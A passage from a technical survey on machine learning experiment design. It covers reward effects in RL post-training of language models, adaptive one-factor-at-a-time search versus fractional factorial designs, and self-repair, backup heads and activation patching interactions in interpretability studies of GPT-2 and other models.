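| Logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 |
| Logic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 |

Random rewards helped Llama on Operation but did not help Qwen on Logic, so their effect depends on the combination of model and task, not just on the model. Correct rewards helped in all six rows.

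The rule has exceptions. Both models also have a high pass@k on a set of counterfactual questions, but rewarding wrong answers lowered Qwen's score from 17.2 to 12.8 and Llama's from 86.4 to 83.2. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 10.2 on SynLogic, a set of puzzles that Qwen handled badly. Pass@k also doesn't identify what the training strengthens. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised Qwen's score on Operation by 10 points, so some of the improvement there may come from formatting.

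Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in general in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They link its success to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. If the model never produces a good answer, training has nothing to reinforce, even if the rewards are accurate.

### Conflicting advice on training techniques

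Papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning also disagree about details of the algorithm, such as whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Dividing by it gives great weight to rare outcomes on very easy or very hard problems. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the single wrong one has an advantage of −3.9, whereas in an evenly split group every advantage is +1 or −1. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division.

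In *Tricks or Traps?*, Zihe Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such techniques within one software framework, varying data difficulty, model size, and whether the model was a base model or had already learned to follow instructions. Dividing by the standard deviation did harm when nearly all the answers to a problem received the same reward, so whether the advice to drop it holds depends on the data.

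The effects of two other techniques depended on the model's earlier training. One gives every token equal weight in the loss, so that long answers count for more than short ones. It helped base models but did little for instruction-trained ones. The other raises the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. It helped instruction-trained models but did little for base ones. Two groups could test the same technique carefully and give opposite advice because they started from different models. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL results show a similar dependence between numerical precision and the loss function.

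From these results, Liu and colleagues built a simple recipe for base models that combines equal token weights with a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. It outperformed GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO. But all their models belonged to the Qwen3 family, and Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The recipe still needs testing on another model family and on problems newer than the model.

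## When changing one factor at a time is the better choice

Although one-at-a-time comparisons can mislead, they correctly answer one common question about a finished system. With a small change to the procedure, they also become an efficient way to search for a better system.

### Three questions about a recipe

A developer with a working recipe may want to know which parts they could remove, how much a part contributes to recipes in general, or which combination of parts is best. Each question needs a different experiment.

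Leave-one-out ablation shows which individual parts a recipe can do without, even if the parts interact strongly. If the score stays the same without part A, the developer can delete A, because the result includes A's interactions with everything that remains. Apart from seed noise, the answer is exact for that recipe. Most runs in a factorial design would test recipes that nobody plans to use.

However, the answer applies to only one deletion. If two parts are redundant with each other, as in the earlier example, the developer can delete either one but not both, so they need to repeat the comparison on the smaller system after each deletion.

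Researchers who publish a method for others to add to their own systems care about how much it contributes to recipes in general. That contribution is an average over many contexts, so measuring it calls for a factorial design.

A developer looking for the best recipe only needs to find the right setting for each factor, not to estimate any effect accurately. The developer can benefit from an interaction without measuring it.

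### Adaptive one-at-a-time search

An ordinary ablation returns to the same reference after every change. An adaptive search moves the reference whenever it finds an improvement:

1. Run a starting configuration.
2. Change one factor and run the new configuration.
3. Keep the change if the score is the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
4. Go on to the next factor, until each one has changed once.

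This search takes n + 1 runs for n on/off factors. In Box and Hunter's three-factor example, the baseline scores 2. Adding A raises the score to 10, and then adding B raises it to 12. Adding C lowers it to 4, so the search drops C. The search finds the best of the eight configurations in these four runs. One of the two half fractions, also with four runs, makes every factor look useless or harmful.

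The order in which factors are tested can change the result. A search that starts with C keeps it, because C alone scores 6. It then adds A, rejects B and ends with a score of 8. A second pass through the factors removes C, adds B and reaches 12. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers with repeated passes of this kind.

### Simulated searches on 66 engineering results

Most statistics textbooks advise against changing one factor at a time. Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, traces a minority view to the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1947 they objected that a factorial design "devotes observations to exploring regions that may be of no interest", and proposed adjusting the experiment at each stage to the results so far. In 1973 the statistician Cuthbert Daniel pointed out that scientists who change one factor at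 a time can react to each result as it arrives. Daniel thought they could learn much this way only if the effects were at least three or four times the random error of one run. With a seed noise of 0.004 nats, that threshold is 0.012 to 0.016 nats, and all of Sengupta's main effects except the gate's exceed it.

Frey, a mechanical engineer at MIT, began working on the question after studying a farm equipment maker. In a recorded lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), Frey recalls that the company listed 30 planned experiments but had reports on only five. Some of the others had stopped when test equipment broke down, and some when the engineers found a solution that was good enough. An adaptive search that stops early still leaves the best configuration found so far, while an unfinished factorial loses its balance. In simulations by Frey's group, adaptive search did better than factorial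 designs even when every experiment ran to the end, although the group had expected this only if experimenters often abandoned their experiments.

Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer published a larger comparison in 2003, using 66 sets of results from full factorial experiments on 27 engineering systems. Because a full factorial includes the result of every configuration, they could simulate both adaptive search and a fractional factorial on the same data. They added random noise and gave adaptive search as many runs as the smallest resolution III fraction. For the fraction, they estimated the main effects and set each factor to the level that the estimates showed was better.

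The table shows the average percentage of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 0 is the average configuration and 100 is the best. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between configurations that main effects do not explain. Noise is the standard deviation of one run divided by the standard deviation of the true results across configurations.

| Interaction strength | Adaptive, no noise | Fraction, no noise | Adaptive, noise 0.4 | Fraction, noise 0.4 | Adaptive, noise 1.0 | Fraction, noise 1.0 |
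|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100 | 99 | 94 | 94 | 69 | 75 |
| 10% to 25% | 96 | 90 | 86 | 86 | 64 | 70 |
| 25% to 50% | 86 | 67 | 77 | 63 | 56 | 50 |
| Over 50% | 80 | 39 | 72 | 37 | 59 | 35 |

Frey's rule is that adaptive one-factor-at-a-time search gives more improvement on average than a fractional factorial design if noise is below a quarter of the combined factor effects, or if interactions account for more than a quarter of them. The fractional design is better when interactions are weak and noise is high, because it averages several runs for every decision.

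One of the 66 cases, a process for spraying a ceramic coating with few pores, shows how a correct main effect can lead to the wrong setting. Averaged over the other three factors, a higher rate of detonations raised porosity from 4.7% to 6.3%. But with the other factors at their best settings, the higher rate lowered porosity from 2.13% to 1.02%, the best result in the experiment. Without noise, the fraction always led to 2.13% or 2.17%. Adaptive search reached 1.02% from some starting points and orders, and averaged 1.5%.

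The comparison used only the smallest available fractional designs, and the simulated experimenter made no follow-up runs to separate aliases. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, engineers in industry replied that they rarely use resolution III designs, which they consider too risky, and usually run larger fractions.

### Why adaptive search benefits from interactions it cannot measure

In 2006 Frey and Hungjen Wang explained these results with a mathematical model. Each factor x_i is +1 or −1, and the score is

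y = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j + ε

The second sum covers every pair of factors. The main-effect coefficients β_i, the interaction coefficients β_ij and the noise ε are random, with mean zero and standard deviations σ_M, σ_I and σ_ε. When the search changes the first of n factors, half the difference between the two scores combines that factor's main effect, its n − 1 interactions and the noise of two runs. Its variance is

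V = σ_M² + (n − 1)σ_I² + σ_ε²/2

The search chooses the setting that the main effect favours with probability

P = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(σ_M/√V)

Replacing σ_M in the numerator with σ_I gives the probability that the interaction between the first two factors ends up improving the score.

With seven factors, interactions a quarter as large as main effects, and noise as large as main effects, the first main effect has a 76% probability of helping and the first interaction has a 56% probability. A single interaction is therefore only slightly more likely to help than to hurt, but seven factors have 21 pairwise interactions, so these small advantages can add up. Larger interactions are more likely to help than average ones, and the probability can reach about 80% if the first interaction is the largest. The experimenter measures the combined effect of each change and its interactions, and can benefit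 from it without separating them.

If noise is low, adaptive search gets about 80% of the way to the best configuration in eight runs, while a full factorial would take 128 runs. Adaptive search and the resolution III fraction break even at roughly the values in the example, where interactions make up about 16% of the variation and the noise is about 0.35 on the scale of the table. The simulations on real data give nearly the same break-even point.

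Under this requirement, a typical effect has to be about twice the noise when measured as the full difference between a factor's two settings, as in the other examples here. MIT OpenCourseWare describes the requirement as looser than Daniel's because the noise can be as large as a typical main effect, but it measures that effect by β_i, which is half the full difference.

### Do the engineering data apply to neural networks?

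In 2006, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey studied 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. About 41% of main effects were active, meaning they stood out from the noise, compared with about 11% of two-factor interactions. About a third of the interactions were active when both factors had active main effects, and about one in 200 when neither did. The data support hierarchy and heredity as general tendencies. But a system with ten factors has 45 pairs, and at a rate of 11% about five of them would interact.

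These rates may not carry over to neural networks. Most of the experiments concerned physical processes such as welding, coating and chemical synthesis, where the factors are often temperatures, speeds or amounts. Machine learning developers often add a component to make up for a weakness in another, which makes interactions more likely. The interaction strengths in the 2003 study may also be too high, because many of the original experiments had only one run per configuration and the researchers had to count any noise as interaction.

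The comparison between the two search methods is more likely to carry over because it depends on the pattern of scores, not on what the factors are. In Sengupta's experiment, the gains were mostly additive: pairwise interactions explain about 4% of the variation, and the noise is about 0.06. The experiment therefore belongs in the first row of the table, where both methods find nearly the best configuration.

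Akbar's retrieval results belong in the third row. The interaction between attention type (Polar or NoPE) and memory explains about 30% of the variation. A search that starts from NoPE without memory and tries Polar first will reject it, because retrieval falls from 4.0% to 2.5%. The search then adds memory and stops at 8.6%. If it adds memory first, it will then accept Polar and reach 50.3%. The search that tries Polar first would also reach 50.3% if it made a second pass.

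### Where adaptive search gets stuck

Repeated passes do not help at a local optimum, a configuration that no single change can improve. The baseline is a local optimum in the earlier synergistic example, where two parts help only together. A search that starts from the baseline rejects both parts however often it tries them, but one that starts from the full system keeps them.

The starting point matters much more than the order of the factors, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. In a study of a metal-forming process, Frey's group simulated engineers who had a 75% chance of guessing the better setting of each factor. At every level of noise, an adaptive search from their guesses beat both a search from a random start and a design based on fractional factorials. A recipe that developers have improved for years may be a similarly good start, but if they improved it one change at a time, it may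 also be a local optimum.

When a developer knows that two parts depend on each other, as with the data representation and training objective in the DAGLoop example, the search can switch them together as a single factor. This doesn't help with pairs whose dependence nobody suspects.

Noise can also mislead the search, which compares each new result with the best one so far. That best result is more likely than the others to have had a lucky seed, and one lucky run can make the search reject several real improvements. Repeating the current best configuration with new seeds reduces this risk but requires extra runs.

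An adaptive search also has to be run one configuration at a time, because each result determines the next run. A developer with enough hardware can train all 16 configurations of a fractional design at once and finish sooner, even though the design uses more compute.

To compete with larger fractional designs, Frey's group began testing ensembles of adaptive searches. With seven factors, four searches take 32 runs and eight take 64, the same as two common fractional designs. Starting the searches from different points makes it less likely that they all end at the same poor local optimum.

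### The Morris method

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris published a related method for finding the important inputs of a computer simulation. It also changes one input at a time from several random starting points, but the experimenter keeps every change, whether or not it improves the result, because the purpose is to measure effects.

Each walk starts at a random configuration and changes every factor once. The difference between two successive results, divided by the size of the change in the factor, is an elementary effect. With k factors, r walks take r(k + 1) runs and give each factor r elementary effects from different contexts. Experimenters usually choose r between 5 and 15. Ten walks with ten factors take 110 runs, compared with 1,024 for the full factorial.

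Three numbers summarize the effects of each factor:

- The mean μ measures the factor's average effect.
- The standard deviation σ is large if the effect depends on the context, because of an interaction or, for a numerical factor, a curved response.
- The mean absolute value μ*, a later addition, stays large when positive and negative effects cancel in μ.

In Box and Hunter's example, adding A changes the score by 8, 4, 2 or −2, depending on B and C. If the walks covered these contexts equally, the mean effect μ would be 3, the mean absolute effect μ* would be 4, and the standard deviation σ would be about 3.6. Because the spread is larger than the mean, the average is an unreliable guide to A's effect in any one context.

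For on/off factors, μ estimates the main effect when the walks start at random points. If every walk instead started with all factors off and turned them on in a random order, μ would estimate the Shapley value. The method is a compromise between an ablation table and a factorial design. It shows which factors are involved in interactions, but not which other factors they interact with, and its averages are less precise than those of a factorial with the same number of runs.

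Morris designed the method for simulations that give the same result every time, but training runs vary with the seed. An elementary effect is the difference between two runs, so seed noise of 0.004 nats produces a σ of about 0.0057 nats even if the factors don't interact. Only a clearly larger σ is evidence of an interaction.

### Joint search over data and model settings

Bayesian optimization is a more flexible adaptive search that can change many factors at once. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that estimates the score of every untested configuration and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries a configuration that looks promising or informative.

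In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA using JoBS, a system that searches over the shares of nine data sources and ten model settings, such as which layers to adapt. The search was limited to 50,000 training steps, enough for 50 full runs of 1,000 steps. JoBS used 30,000 steps for 30 full runs and trained a neural network on them to predict a run's final score from its first 100 steps. It used the remaining 20,000 steps for 200 short trials.

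On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, JoBS reached 86.0% accuracy. The researchers also tried all 20 combinations of separate choices for the data and the model settings, including the defaults, and the best scored 75.2%. The data and model settings can interact strongly. Choosing the settings with a method called DARTS raised accuracy by 1.2 points with the default data but lowered it by 7.6 points with data selected for diversity.

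JoBS's 11-point lead comes at least partly from the benchmark scores it received as feedback throughout its search, which the separate methods could not use. Running the same optimizer on the data alone, and then on the model settings alone, would isolate the benefit of searching over both together.

JoBS also does not estimate what each setting contributes. Its later trials concentrate on recipes with high predicted scores, so they are an uneven sample for calculating average effects. A developer who wants to simplify the winning recipe can follow the search with leave-one-out, which takes one full run of 1,000 steps for each setting.

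## Backup components and self-repair in language models

When a researcher ablates one component of a trained network, the remaining components can change their behavior and partly compensate for it. This is called self-repair, and it makes the measured effect of the ablation smaller than the component's original contribution.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The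 right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. The main types are:

- **Duplicate token heads** detect that one name, here John, has occurred twice. Two other types of head help with this.
- **S-inhibition heads** use that information to steer later heads away from the repeated subject (the S in their name).
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. There are three.
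- **Negative name mover heads** attend to the same name but lower its logit. There are two.
- **Backup name mover heads** do little of this work until the name movers are missing. There are eight.

The researchers found the backups unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that there were no others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then remeasured each remaining head's direct effect on the output and labelled the eight with the strongest effects as backups. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the subject.

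A proposed circuit can match the intact model and still leave out such backups. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The circuit alone reached 87% of the model's logit difference, but a search found sets K for which the gap was as large as 3.09. The 26 heads are therefore not the whole mechanism.

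### How a backup hides two contributions

Gong and colleagues measured the overlap between name movers and backups by zero ablation, on prompts where the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Separate effects added up | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. With the name movers and the backups as two factors, the name movers contribute 0.28 when the backups are on and 1.00 when they are off (1.30 − 0.30). The interaction is −0.72, more than twice the magnitude of the effect of ablating either group alone.

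The two groups are largely redundant, so a leave-one-out table would understate the importance of both. Even with all 11 heads removed, the logit difference is 1.27, so other components must also support the right name.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when later layers can change in response to the ablation.

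For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of layer 20. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

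Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

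They also use a toy model to show why the total effect cannot distinguish a backup from erasure. Suppose an early component normally outputs x = u and a later one adds f, giving x + f. With erasure, f = −x, so the result is always 0. With a backup, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u when the early component fails and x = 0, so the result is always u. Ablating the early component leaves the result unchanged in both cases.

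### Mechanisms of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from the models' training distribution. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

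Many late-layer heads showed self-repair in every model family tested, but the repair was incomplete and noisy. For the same head, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the head's original effect on others. The researchers describe three possible sources.

The simplest is normalization. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

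(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output. The researchers estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough guide.

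In anti-erasure, a later neuron stops cancelling a signal once that signal is removed. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that depends on the head adds −0.7x, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest one restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text.

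The third possibility is more speculative. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one signalling that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda found that the IOI backups also move names in other text, where nothing has been ablated. However, some basic types of head do not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

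### Conditional co-ablation

Searching for backups by ablating every combination of heads would take far too many runs. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer runs, conditional co-ablation, which starts from a set of primary components S that the researcher already knows. It measures every other component u twice, once with S intact and once with S removed.

Let z(M) be the list of logits after ablating the components in M. The two effects of ablating u are

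d(u) = z(∅) − z(u)

d(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u)

and the score is

score(u) = E[d(u | S)] − E[d(u)]

The function E turns a list of logit changes v into one number:

E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

Here p_i is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. E is therefore a variance, averaged over prompts. A shift that is equal for all tokens doesn't affect E, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score means that ablating u matters much more once S is removed. The method doesn't require the correct answers to the prompts. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 passes over the prompts, plus one with the intact model.

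Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. Let q be 1 when the primary set is on and 0 when it is off, and let the logits be

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

where b is the backup's activation, normally 1, and w is the contribution that both can supply. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the logits. With q = 1, ablating b changes nothing, and the derivative of the logits with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n. Any score based only on a component's own activation, derivative and ablation effect must therefore rate b and n equally. With q = 0, ablating b removes w entirely, while ablating n still does nothing.

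The proof does not cover comparisons between components. In the intact model, simply ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlates with that of the name movers finds the backups almost as well as the new method does.

The researchers tested the method on the eight known backups. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head:

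| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best single-head attribution score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups are among the eight highest-ranked heads.

Several controls support the result. Any severe damage might make other heads more important, so the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. All the backups are in the last three layers, but ranking only the heads in those layers still gave an AUC of 0.909. Holding the normalization fixed raised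 the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the signal.

They also checked whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads.

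Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 tests on four circuits, the score's rank correlation with the repair each head carried was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. Of the circuits studied, only GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has a list of known backups.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later units already oppose the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. On this account, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair even though the model does not recruit anything after the ablation.

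To test this they varied the signal gradually. Four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether factual statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

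a(λ) = m − λΔ/2, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0 the neuron carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer.

At each dose, they measured how much later directions contributed to the right verdict. A direction is a fixed vector that a neuron or part of a head adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Its contribution E_r is the drop in the verdict's logit difference when its activation takes the value it has on the partner statement at the same dose. The proposed law is a straight line:

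E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A direction with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. One Gemma neuron is a counterweight, with the fitted line −0.33 − 0.73λ on true statements. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.33 when the core is neutral (λ = 0) and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed (λ = −1). A researcher who saw only the first two values could mistake the rise for a response to damage.

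Of 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses.

These results support a smooth, roughly linear response, but not an exactly linear one. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. The responses level off beyond λ = −1. The 68 directions counted have a nonzero slope, but a straight line did not necessarily fit each one better than every alternative. All 68 come from one task, and the researchers chose the candidates because their output vectors promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the ratio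 of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere.

If this account is right, it could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Setting an activation to zero corresponds to a dose of 2m/Δ, which varies by prompt, so this standard ablation removes the signal on some prompts and reverses or strengthens it on others.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers list five of them as backups, but the strongest is a negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10, whose slope of −0.89 is seven times the next largest. Earlier research showed that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are off.

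### Recruited backups or released opposition

A nonzero slope is itself an interaction, because a direction contributes own_r + γ_r when the core is intact and own_r when the core is neutral. Both accounts therefore predict that single ablations can mislead and that joint damage can differ from the sum of the separate effects.

Both accounts also allow a gradual response. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is almost linear, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. This fits the dose law but does not rule out backups, because the effect of ablating b in the formula from the proof, (1 − q)w, is also linear in q. A perfectly dormant backup is thus a special case of the dose law, in which own_r and γ_r cancel in the intact model.

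The slope alone therefore cannot decide between the accounts, but a unit's contribution in the intact model can. It is negative for a unit that opposes the signal, and zero or slightly positive for a backup in reserve. The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured suggest that GPT-2 small has both kinds:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
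| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

As a group, the backups support the right name before the ablation and support it more afterward, so their compensation is poorly described as a loss of opposition. The other heads, which include the negative name movers, go from opposing the right name to supporting it. This change accounts for about half of the compensation, and a search for backups alone would miss much of that half.

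The studies also disagree about particular heads. Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. But the first group set all three name movers to zero, while the second changed the signal in two and left the third free to respond.

### Separating the two in larger models

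Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both processes in the same experiment. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and split the resulting loss H into four parts:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, R is the reduction in suppression by heads like the negative name movers, B is the net change in all the other components, and N is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other components. Because B is a net change, it may include weaker opposition from some components as well as true backups.

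Another test suggests that the two processes have different triggers. The researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as expected if they respond directly to that output. The backup heads hardly changed, so their response to a full ablation probably depends on changes elsewhere in the model.

The balance also shifts with size. In the Pythia family of models, Gupta and colleagues removed similar amounts of direct contribution and then prevented some heads from responding, by holding them at their outputs from the intact model:

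| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all heads free | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model made up for the whole loss, mostly by reducing suppression. The largest made up for about a third of the removed contribution. Its backups still helped, since holding them fixed added 0.30 to the loss, but it had less suppression to reduce. In the intact models, the suppressing heads lower the logit difference by an amount equal to 25% of its value at 410 million parameters and 5% at 12 billion.

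On this task, ablating a head understates its direct contribution much more in a small model than in a large one. All the prompts follow IOI templates, so the trend may not hold for other behaviours.

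## Interaction terms hidden in activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher can insert a component's corrupted output into a clean run, or its clean output into a corrupted run. The two measurements differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions of patching noising and denoising. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that changes something the behaviour depends on. In the IOI task, the corrupted prompt could replace Mary and John with three different names, so that no name occurs twice.

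Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. If performance drops, the component was necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces the component's output with its clean output. If the behaviour returns, that output was sufficient to restore it.

With the component and the rest of the model as two factors, each either clean (1) or corrupted (0), the four possible runs form a 2×2 table:

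| | Rest clean | Rest corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | y(1, 1), the clean run | y(1, 0), the denoising run |
| Component corrupted | y(0, 1), the noising run | y(0, 0), the corrupted run |

For an attention head, "the rest" is everything else in the residual stream at that point, including the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers recompute their outputs in all four runs.

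Each kind of patching compares the two cells in one column:

noising effect = y(1, 1) − y(0, 1)

denoising effect = y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)

Subtracting the second from the first gives y(1, 1) − y(0, 1) − y(1, 0) + y(0, 0), which is the interaction I from the first section. Therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + I

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this result using causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In mediation terms, denoising, an add-one-in comparison, measures the pure indirect effect, while noising, a leave-one-out comparison, measures that effect plus an interaction. Researchers usually rank components by noising, so most rankings include the interaction.

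The word "pure" can mislead, because the denoising effect also depends on context. It is the component's effect when the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt.

### How a leading name mover drops to twelfth place

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table shows the effects for six heads, in logits. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

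| Head | Type | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
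| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest denoising effect of any head. But corrupting the same output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Self-repair is a likely reason.

Heimersheim and Nanda expected backups to weaken a component's measured effect but usually leave it visible, because the Hydra study found that about 30% of the effect remained. L9H9 keeps only 11% of its denoising effect. The effect of L9H6 reverses sign, because its clean output improves the model's answer in the corrupted run, but replacing that output in the clean run also improves the answer.

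These are averages, and the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect.

### Similar prompts and small interactions

How much the interaction changes the ranking depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the noising and denoising effects of all the heads in a model:

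| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
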